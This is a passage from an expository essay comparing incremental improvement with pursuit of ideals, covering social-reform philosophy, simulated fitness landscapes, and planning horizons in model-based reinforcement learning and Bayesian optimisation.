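Other philosophers defend ideals as provisional guides. Hankins and colleagues mention Jeff Carroll and Lisa Herzog, who would adjust the ideal as society explores and learns. This approach resembles receding-horizon control. It answers the complaint that ideals change. But if a society goes from 50 to 40 for the sake of an ideal and then revises that ideal, the sacrifice may have been for nothing. Provisional ideals are therefore safest when the early steps towards them require little sacrifice or are worthwhile for other reasons.

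### Getting better at getting better

Barrett proposes that reformers aim to make society more "progressive", meaning better at improving itself. A progressive society tries many promising reforms, learns from the results, keeps the successes and drops the failures. It benefits from the option value of reforms it can undo.

A democratic government can try reforms one after another and vote on which to keep. Regions or social groups can also try different rules at the same time, as states do with driving ages. Barrett argues that nobody has to identify the most progressive society, because reformers can look for nearby improvements, such as correcting a bias in how governments evaluate policies. This is a reply to critics who might object that the most progressive society is as hard to identify as the most just one.

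This is local search applied to a society's capacity to search. It avoids long forecasts, but it can still stop short of a better arrangement if reaching it means passing through a worse one. A government that reverses every reform with bad early results would restore the chemical monopoly before introducing the pollution charge. Barrett accepts that a society should sometimes give up an immediate improvement to learn more, but the society would still need some reason to think that a reform with bad first results would work well when combined with another.

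Barrett later qualified the case for experiments in *Social experimentation in an unjust world* (Barrett and Buchanan, 2023), which lists four problems: experiments may provide no relevant information, people may not run the informative ones, governments may not use the results, and the risks may be unacceptable. Injustice can make all four worse. For instance, a powerful group could block any trial that threatened its privileges. Barrett and Buchanan conclude that experimentation may even do harm in severely unjust societies.

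### Climbers and ideal-seekers compared

Hankins and colleagues thought both sides had been guessing about how often these difficulties arise, so they simulated them. Their landscape was a 33-by-33 grid in which each square represented a possible society. The two axes stood for any two features, such as how inclusive a country's politics is and how centralised its economy is. A computer placed between 1 and 19 peaks at random, made one the highest, and gave the other squares values that changed smoothly from one to the next. The edges joined up, so nobody could get stuck at a border.

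Two kinds of agent then moved one square at a time:

- *Improvers* looked at the eight surrounding squares and moved to the most valuable one. They stopped when none was better than their own.
- *Ideal-seekers* looked at the three surrounding squares closest to the ideal and moved to the most valuable of those, even if it was worse than their own. They stopped at the ideal.

The researchers created 500 landscapes for each of ten peak counts and started 250 agents per strategy at random places in every landscape. This gave 1.25 million runs per strategy.

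Every ideal-seeker reached the ideal, but only 35% of improvers did. On average, improvers stopped at 73% of the ideal's value. Hankins and colleagues describe this figure as the value of the lesser peaks where improvers got stuck, but it also includes the runs that reached the ideal. Those that fell short must have averaged about 58%, since

$$0.35 \times 100 + 0.65 \times 58 \approx 73.$$

The same calculation shows an effect of the number of peaks that the averages hide.

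| Peaks | Improvers that reached the ideal | Average stopping value, all improvers | Implied value for those that fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 59% | About 11% |
| 9 or more | 29% | 78% | About 69% |
| All landscapes | 35% | 73% | About 58% |

Nearly half the improvers failed even when there was only one peak, and so no lesser peaks to get stuck on. They stopped on flat ground, where no neighbouring square was better. Adding peaks made improvers less likely to reach the highest peak, but it also left less flat ground, so those that failed stopped much higher up. Some failures therefore came from the rule that improvers stop on flat ground instead of crossing it.

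Ideal-seekers went through declines on the way to their success. About 17% of their steps led downwards, and they spent 12% of the journey below their starting value. If a step takes a generation, about one generation in six would see its society get worse. The researchers counted these declines but did not measure their depth. The average value along the way was nearly the same for both strategies, but that average excludes the time after the agents stop, when ideal-seekers would have the advantage.

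### Adding obstacles

In a second experiment, Hankins and colleagues removed between 3% and 39% of the squares at random to represent societies that nobody could bring about in practice. They ran each strategy 16.25 million times.

| | Improvers | Ideal-seekers |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the ideal | 31% | 67% |
| Average stopping value, all runs | 70% | 79% |
| Average stopping value, runs that fell short | 56% | 37% |
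| Stopped below their starting value | 0% | 6% |

Obstacles hurt ideal-seekers much more. With 6% of the squares missing, 98% of ideal-seekers still reached the ideal, but with about a third missing, only 39% did, and 13% ended up worse off than they began. From a sample of 100 paths, the researchers estimate that about 40% of all ideal-seekers reach the ideal with only occasional setbacks, and another 26% reach it after long and substantial losses.

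An agent that cares only about the average final result should still seek the ideal, which averages 79%, compared with 70% for step-by-step improvement. An agent that wants to avoid a bad outcome has a reason to improve step by step instead, because it will never end below its starting point.

The ideal-seekers' failures also depend on how the researchers defined the strategy. An ideal-seeker may not step sideways or backwards, so it gets stuck when all three squares closest to the ideal are missing. A hiker who knew where the summit was would go round the gap. Hankins and colleagues considered a more flexible rule but doubted that it would still count as aiming at the ideal, unless the agent knew a complete path. Their concern about the definition is reasonable, but it need not affect which strategy a reformer chooses.

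### What if the ideal is in the wrong place?

The simulation favours ideal-seekers most by assuming that they know exactly where the ideal lies. Hankins and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and suggest testing agents that are unsure of the ideal's location. The simulation therefore does not test Gaus's main objection to ideals.

A rough calculation shows how much it could matter. Agents started at random squares, worth on average about 24% of the ideal. Suppose an ideal-seeker in the first experiment has the right location with probability $q$, and otherwise walks to a square no better than a random one and stays there. Its average final value is

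$$24 + 76q,$$

which exceeds the improvers' 73 only if $q$ is above about 64%. Few political theories deserve that much confidence.

The result changes if an ideal-seeker that arrives at a disappointing place can start climbing from there. Climbing from a random starting point leads to 73 on average, so the ideal-seeker's expected final value would be $73 + 27q$, which is never lower than the improvers'. This assumes that it can recognise its mistake and is free to move on, and it would still have suffered any losses on the way. A small error about the location would matter even less, because neighbouring squares have similar values and the agent could climb the rest of the way. An uncertain ideal is most dangerous when its followers refuse to reconsider or have made changes they cannot undo.

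The percentages are weak evidence about real societies, because the grid has only two features and its values change smoothly. A real society has thousands of features, and a small change in the law can have large effects. The simulation is more useful for showing which facts determine the result: how much of the landscape is flat, how many routes are closed, and whether the ideal is where people think it is.

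### What a crude map can do

An agent may be able to find a promising region without knowing the best plan. Giovanni Gavetti and Daniel Levinthal's *Looking Forward and Looking Backward* (2000) simulated firms on NK landscapes. Each firm had a simplified map that covered only a few of its decisions. For every combination of those decisions, the map gave the average value over all possible settings of the rest. The firm chose the combination with the best average, then improved the remaining decisions in small steps. Even a very crude map helped, mainly because the firm began its local search in a better region.

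Suppose a shop can sell cheap goods or luxury goods. Plans for a cheap shop average 40, and the local optima among them are worth 50 and 60. Plans for a luxury shop average 60, with local optima worth 70 and 100. An owner who starts with a random plan and improves it step by step, with an equal chance of ending at any of the four optima, will get 70 on average. An owner who knows only the two averages will start with a luxury shop and get 85 on average.

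The map can mislead if the highest peak is in a poor region. If the better cheap shop were worth 130 instead of 60, the random starter would average 87.5 and the owner with the map would still get 85. Maps are also little help when everything interacts. With ten fully interacting decisions, a map of three of them divides the 1,024 options into eight groups of 128. The group averages typically differ by only about 0.01, while options within a group vary about ten times as much. With no interaction, small steps reach the top without a map. Crude maps therefore help most when interactions are strong enough to create traps but weak enough for good plans to resemble one another.

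Other people can also help an agent leave a local optimum. Gaus draws on a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which problem-solvers have different ideas about which options are similar. Pollock's delivery agent got stuck because it could swap only one plan at a time, but a colleague who thought in terms of whole trips might have seen the better option as an obvious next step. A group is stuck only if none of its members can see a nearby improvement. Gaus cautions, however, that an option that seems close to the present to one person may seem very distant to others, who may then be unable to judge whether it is an improvement.

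### One peak, but a very long climb

Even if a landscape has only one peak, an agent that always moves uphill may take far too long to reach it. *When Is Local Search Both Effective and Efficient?* (Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez, 2026) discusses landscapes where this happens to steepest ascent, which always takes the largest available improvement. With $7n$ yes-or-no choices, steepest ascent can need at least $2^n$ steps. For 210 choices, that is more than a billion steps, although an uphill route of at most 210 steps always exists.

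The example comes from work by Armin Haken and Michael Luby in 1988. Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez proved that it belongs to a class of landscapes on which many other local methods are fast. One of these methods picks at random among all available improvements. Its average number of steps grows no faster than roughly the square of the number of choices, and the square of 210 is only 44,100.

In this class, some choices have a right answer whatever the others are. Further choices have a right answer once those are settled, and so on. A method that picks improvements at random soon sets the basic choices correctly, and after that, undoing them is never an improvement. Steepest ascent can delay a basic choice that brings only a small gain while it repeatedly changes choices that depend on it and bring larger gains.

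A government that always adopts the reform with the largest immediate benefit could make the same mistake. For example, it might keep rewriting its rules on mortgages and farm loans instead of first creating a reliable land register, which would bring little benefit at first but would settle what those rules should be. Haken and Luby built their landscape to be as awkward as possible, so it does not show that this is common, only that an agent in no danger of getting stuck may still need to think about the order of its improvements.

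## How far ahead is it worth planning with a learned model?

An agent can avoid some local optima by looking further ahead, but it then depends on more distant forecasts, which are usually less accurate. Machine learning researchers can measure this trade-off directly by varying the planning horizon and the accuracy of the model, and running the same task thousands of times.

### How one-step errors compound

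A learned model usually predicts one step at a time. To look ten steps ahead, the agent feeds each prediction back into the model, so every step after the first starts from a state that is already slightly wrong. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a standard bound on the result. Suppose each prediction is off by at most $\epsilon$, and the real system multiplies the distance between two states by at most $L$ at each step. After $k$ steps, the error is at most

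$$\epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1}).$$

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had proved a similar bound for models that predict probabilities. If a robot's model is off by at most 1 centimetre per step, the largest possible errors in centimetres are:

| Steps ahead | Differences shrink ($L = 0.8$) | Differences persist ($L = 1$) | Differences grow ($L = 1.2$) |
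|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 10 | 26 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 20 | 187 |
| 50 | 5 | 50 | About 45,000 |

The same one-step accuracy can therefore support a plan of any length in one system and fail within twenty steps in another. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) describes growing differences as normal for chaotic systems and for robots that handle objects. It proposes predicting the distant state in a single jump, which avoids feeding errors back into the model, but acknowledges that this only shifts the difficulty to learning a harder prediction.

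One-step accuracy is also a poor guide to which model to plan with. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a model on a navigation task. The version with the smallest one-step error was the worst for long-range planning, much as the better forecasting model led to worse plans in Boettiger's fisheries. The versions also differed in how much of the past they took into account, so we can't conclude that accuracy itself made planning worse.

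### Fewer plans to overfit

Planning less far ahead can help for reasons other than compounding errors. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that an agent with little data can make better plans with a horizon shorter than the true one, even with unlimited computation.

They controlled the horizon through the discount factor $\gamma$. An agent with discount factor $\gamma$ looks roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, so 0.99 corresponds to 100 steps and 0.5 to two. They generated 1,000 random problems, each with ten states and two actions. For each problem they created 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 short runs of random actions. The agent estimated a model from each dataset and planned as if the model were true, using discount factors from 0 to 0.99. They scored every plan with a discount factor of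 0.99, regardless of the one used for planning.

The best discount factor rose as the data increased but on average stayed below 0.65. So the agent did best by looking less than three steps ahead, even though rewards a hundred steps away still mattered in these problems.

Jiang and colleagues explain this as overfitting. With two actions in each of ten states, there are 1,024 possible policies. If the agent knows the immediate rewards and considers only those ($\gamma = 0$), the same policy is best under every model of where actions lead. As $\gamma$ rises, more policies could be best under some model, and Jiang and colleagues proved that the number reaches at least 256 when $\gamma$ is close to 1. The agent can then choose the wrong one of these hundreds of policies because of noise in the data.

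Suppose option A pays 1 more than option B today, and both lead to equally good futures. The agent's estimate of the difference between those futures has an error with a standard deviation of 2. An agent that considers the future will wrongly choose B 31% of the time, while one that ignores it will always choose A. But if B's future is actually worth 4 more, the agent that ignores the future still chooses A and loses 3 every time, while the agent that considers it makes that mistake only 7% of the time. Ignoring the future is better on average if B's future is worth more in fewer than about one in ten such choices. With four times as much data, this threshold falls to one in twenty.

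Lowering $\gamma$ is a crude form of shrinkage because it reduces every estimate of the future, however reliable. A planner with a good prior could keep the long horizon and shrink only the unreliable estimates.

Jiang and colleagues also proved a bound on the loss from planning with an estimated model. One part covers the rewards that a short-sighted agent ignores, and falls as $\gamma$ rises. The other covers errors in the model, and rises with $\gamma$ but shrinks as data accumulate. The bound correctly implies that the best $\gamma$ rises with more data, but it is far too loose to set a horizon. For problems like those in the experiment, the agent would need about a million observations of each action in each state before the bound could rule out, with 95% confidence, a loss of half the largest possible value. Cross-validation, in which the agent planned with part of its data and scored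 the plans on the rest, worked much better and came close to the best fixed discount factor at every sample size.

The same pattern appeared when the model was accurate but computing time was limited. In RockSample, a standard test problem, a planner sampled 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 possible futures before each move. An intermediate depth was best every time, and the best depth increased with the number of samples. *POMRL* (2022), which builds on this work, also found that the best horizon lengthens as data accumulate.

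### Short simulations from real states

An agent can pursue distant goals without simulating all the way to them. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robots on 1,000-step tasks. Their algorithm picks a state that the robot has actually visited, simulates a few steps from there with a learned model, and repeats this many times. It uses the simulated steps to improve the robot's policy and its estimates of long-run value. Those estimates replace the rest of the simulation, as a terminal cost does in receding-horizon control.

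Their theory weighs two sources of error. Let $\epsilon_\pi$ measure how much the policy has changed since the robot collected its data, and $\epsilon_m$ the model's one-step error under the new policy. Apart from a constant factor, the bound on the error from simulating $k$ steps simplifies to

$$\frac{\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\epsilon_m}{1-\gamma}.$$

Longer simulations reduce the first term, because they rely less on states chosen by the old policy, but increase the second, because they rely more on the model. One more step is worthwhile as long as $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi$ is larger than $\epsilon_m$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent should simulate 11 steps if $\epsilon_m$ is 90% of $\epsilon_\pi$, 69 steps if it is half, and none if $\epsilon_m$ is larger than $\epsilon_\pi$.

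Janner and colleagues' first, more pessimistic analysis implied that the agent should never use the model. They then measured how quickly the model's error grew as the policy changed, and found that it grew more slowly when the model had more training data. This justified some simulation.

On a task with a four-legged robot, the algorithm performed as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading model-free method did after 3 million. For a one-legged hopping robot, the best schedule lengthened the simulations from one step to 15 during training, but single-step simulations gave much of the same benefit. Simulations of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but produced worse policies, and simulations of 500 steps were too inaccurate to be useful. The model-free method did not catch up even when the researchers let it update its policy as often, so the simulated data itself helped.

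A planner that replans at every step can also look too far ahead. *HaM-World* (2026) tested one on four control tasks and found that the best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 9% to 86% worse than at the usual 6, and planning took three to five times as long.

However, a fixed number of steps is a rough limit, because a model may be accurate for 100 steps from one state but only two from another. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) therefore varies the length of Janner and colleagues' simulations according to where the model seems reliable.

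### Pessimism when the data are fixed

Some agents have to learn from a fixed record, such as a hospital's past treatments, and cannot try anything new while learning. If such an agent overrates an action that nobody in the record took, no experience will correct the error. A search for the best plan tends to select these overrated actions, as the optimizer's curse predicts.

The usual remedy is pessimism. The agent plans for the worst model consistent with the data, or penalises actions whose results it is unsure of, and it keeps its simulations short. This applies robust choice to learning and keeps plans close to what the data cover.

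Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, tried the main alternative, averaging over many plausible models, as advocates of global planning recommend. They illustrate the difference with two slot machines. In the recorded data, the first pays out half the time, and there is nothing about the second. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will play the first machine forever.

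Suppose the second machine pays out either 20% or 80% of the time, with equal probability, and the agent has 100 plays. If ten plays are enough to tell which, an agent that tries the second machine first wins 47 times in the bad case and 80 in the good one. The average is 63.5, compared with 50 for the pessimist. The agent gains this advantage only if it can keep learning once it starts to act and a bad trial does no lasting damage.

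Ni and colleagues found that averaging worked only with long simulations. An agent that simulates $H$ steps adds up the predicted rewards, then adds $\gamma^H$ times its estimate of all later rewards. That estimate is the part most likely to be too high. If it is too high by 50 and $\gamma = 0.99$, it inflates the total by 47.5 after five steps, 18 after 100 and 0.3 after 500. Pessimistic methods can use short simulations because their penalties lower this estimate.

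To control compounding errors, Ni and colleagues trained 100 models and stopped a simulation when the models disagreed more than they did anywhere in the recorded data. They also used a standard technique that limits how far a predicted state can move in one step. In 21 of 23 tasks that lasted 1,000 steps, a quarter of the simulations ran for at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. When the researchers lowered the disagreement threshold to the level that 10% of the recorded data exceeded, the average score on the main group of walking and running tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

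These plans are long but still bounded. The agent limits where it goes, instead of how many steps it takes.

Overall, averaging did not beat pessimism. The best pessimistic method scored 83.6 on the walking and running tasks, compared with 80.1. On tasks where a four-legged robot had to find its way through a maze, the best pessimistic method that learned a model scored 64.9, compared with 28.8. But the results varied with the kind of data:

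| Recorded data | Datasets | Datasets where averaging was among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderately varied | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow | 15 | 3 |

This makes sense, because an agent has more to gain by leaving the data when the recorded behaviour is poor, and can do so more safely when the data cover more situations. However, pessimism does not reliably make up for narrow data. Adding a penalty to Ni and colleagues' method raised its score on one hopping dataset from 54.2 to 105.8, but made it much worse in the mazes.

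The researchers tuned two settings for each dataset by checking performance on the real task, which is common in this field. A hospital with only its records could not do this, so the scores for both approaches are probably too high.

### When a short horizon gets stuck

Planners with short horizons depend on estimates of what happens beyond the horizon, and errors in those estimates can trap them. Bagatella and Martius (2023), in *Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration*, studied agents that learn how valuable each state is for reaching a goal. If the values are correct and the goal is reachable, the agent can always step to a state with a higher value until it reaches the goal. But learned values can contain false peaks, which are states other than the goal with higher estimated values than any nearby state.

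Suppose a robot is in a dead end close to its goal, on the wrong side of a wall. Its value estimate for the dead end is high, and the nearest place with a higher estimate is 13 steps away. The robot will stay put unless its planner looks at least 13 steps ahead.

More generally, a false peak has depth $k$ if its estimate is higher than that of every state within $k$ steps but not every state within $k+1$. A planner with horizon $H$ cannot leave the peak if $H \le k$. If $H$ is greater than the depth of the deepest false peak, the planner can always reach a state with a higher estimate. Bagatella and Martius proved this for a planner that has a perfect model, can stay where it is, and always finds the best sequence of actions. With an imperfect model, lengthening the horizon to escape a false peak also lets the model's errors compound.

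In tests on four simulated tasks, agents had about two hours of exploratory data per task. Planning 15 steps ahead usually beat a policy that only looked for the best next state, especially when a robot arm had to push an object. But the planner often failed in a large maze and on a task that required pressing buttons in the right order.

They solved this by building long routes from short ones. The agent connects states from its records, using value estimates only between states that are fairly close, and multiplies the estimates along a route. If getting from a doorway to a corridor is worth 0.9, and from the corridor to the goal 0.8, then getting from the doorway to the goal is worth 0.72. This greatly improved success in the maze and on the button task. The agent planned over a long distance without relying on any single long-range estimate, but it needed more computation and records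 that covered the route.

### Proposing globally, refining locally

Zhang, Huang and Du (2026), in *World Action Planner*, combine a broad proposal with a local search. Their robot uses a general-purpose AI model that understands images and text, and a second model that generates video of what a planned movement would lead to. The system works in four stages:

1. The first model proposes a goal for the robot's hand, such as a point above a basket.
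2. The video model shows the likely result. If the hand would hit the rim, the first model corrects the goal, for example by raising it.
3. The system tries a grid of nearby goals in the video model, and the first model picks the one with the best result.
4. The robot carries out the movement, and the process starts again.

Zhang and colleagues bound how much worse the chosen action $\hat a$ can be than the best action $a^*$ in a single round. Leaving out constants,

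$$Q(a^*) - Q(\hat a) \lesssim h_{\text{local}}N^{-1/d} + [\epsilon_{\text{proposal}} - h_{\text{global}} - h_{\text{local}}]_+ + \epsilon_{\text{eval}} + \epsilon_{\text{model}} + \epsilon_{\text{rank}}.$$

The first term is the coarseness of the local search, which tries $N$ goals within a radius of $h_{\text{local}}$, where $d$ numbers describe each goal. If a goal is a hand position given by three numbers, halving the gaps between goals takes eight times as many goals. With six numbers, it takes 64 times as many. This is why the system searches over goals instead of detailed motor commands.

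The second term is the part of the proposal's error that the later stages cannot remove, and a negative value counts as zero. If the proposal is 12 centimetres from the best goal, and the correction can move it by 8 centimetres and the local search by another 3, the remaining error is 1 centimetre. The proposal therefore only has to be close enough for the later stages to fix.

The last three terms are errors in correcting the proposal, in the video model and in ranking the results. Trying more goals does not reduce them, so beyond some point extra search brings no benefit under this bound. The bound shows where errors come from but does not guarantee good performance, since nobody knows how large these three terms are in practice.

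The table gives success rates in four kinds of unfamiliar situation. The middle column shows results for a version that acted on its proposals without using the video model. The last column shows results for the best competing method among those that started from the movements of a policy trained on demonstrations.

| Situation | Full system | Without the video model | Best rival of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
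| Familiar tasks in new combinations | 72% | 42% | 20% |
| Objects in new positions | 82% | 38% | 11% |
| New tasks in simulation | 78% | 40% | 18% |
| New tasks on a real robot | 65% | 10% | 5% |

The real-robot figures come from only 40 trials per method, but the differences are large. Without the local search, the proposal and its correction succeeded 58%, 66% and 65% of the time in the three simulated situations, so the search added 13 to 16 percentage points. A method that sampled 16 plans and tested them in a perfect simulator succeeded 46%, 50% and 76% of the time.

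The system is global only in that the one proposal it considers could lie anywhere; it never compares all available plans. It gains mostly by starting its local search in a good region, like the firms with crude maps in Gavetti and Levinthal's simulation.

### Was it locality or a better prior?

Researchers have run a parallel test in Bayesian optimisation, which has no time horizon. The method looks for the best settings for something expensive to test, such as a robot's controller. After each trial, a statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts the result of every untried combination of settings and how uncertain each prediction is. The algorithm uses both to choose the next trial. This works well with a few settings, but for years it did badly with dozens or hundreds.

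Eriksson, Pearce and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization*, responded with a local method, TuRBO. It fits a separate model in each of one or more trust regions and resizes a region after a run of successes or failures. When it has several regions, it gives more trials to the promising ones.

TuRBO beat global methods on most of its tests. On a robot-pushing task with 14 settings, it scored about 9.4 after 2,000 trials, compared with a reported 8.3 after 30,000 trials for an earlier global method. On an artificial problem with 200 settings, the standard global methods made little progress. Eriksson and colleagues also trained one model on 4,000 results from 20 small regions, and a separate local model on the 200 results from each region. The local models had a lower prediction error in all 50 repetitions, by about 9% on average.

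*Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi, 2024) weakened this evidence for local search by identifying a problem with the global methods' prior. A Gaussian process has a *length scale*, which determines how far apart two configurations can be before the result of one no longer helps predict the result of the other. Typical distances between configurations grow with the square root of the number of settings, $D$, but the usual priors did not increase the length scale to match.

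With a common form of the model and a length scale of 0.5, two random points a typical distance apart have a correlation of about $e^{-D/3}$, where $D$ is the number of settings. This is 14% with six settings, 0.03% with 24 and practically zero with 60. With many settings, the model therefore treats nearly every untried combination as unrelated to its data. If the length scale grows from 0.5 at six settings in proportion to $\sqrt{D}$, the correlation stays at 14%.

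With this one main change, standard global search matched or beat TuRBO on real-world tasks with 12 to 32 settings. It was the best method tested on three of five larger tasks, including one with 6,392 settings. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) reports that Hvarfner and colleagues' prior has become the default in BoTorch, a widely used software library. It also shows that a prior may not be necessary, because estimating the length scales from the data worked about as well if the estimation started from values that grew with $\sqrt{D}$. When the estimation started from fixed values, the search did no better than random on the two largest tasks.

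Much of TuRBO's advantage therefore came from compensating for a bad prior. Points inside a small region are close together, so even a model with too short a length scale can use results at one point to predict results at another. Hvarfner and colleagues also proved that when distant points are uninformative under the model, a standard rule for choosing trials stays close to the best point found so far. The global methods Eriksson and colleagues tested used a different rule and had the opposite problem, devoting too many trials to exploration.

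Local search still matters. Hvarfner and colleagues' method starts half of its search for each new trial near the best result so far, and *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* concludes that methods which encourage local search suit these problems better. Hvarfner and colleagues also expect local models to do better when a function behaves differently across regions. *Large-Scale Bayesian Optimisation Using Uncertainty-Calibrated Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models with Trust Regions* (2026) combines the two approaches, using trust regions to guide the search and a model that shares information between those regions.

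The episode supports the Bayesian reply to the optimizer's curse, since a better prior removed much of the apparent need to restrict the search. But researchers took more than four years after TuRBO to find that prior, even though they were working on problems where they could run as many tests as they liked. Meanwhile, local search gave good results without anyone having to know what was wrong with the global model.
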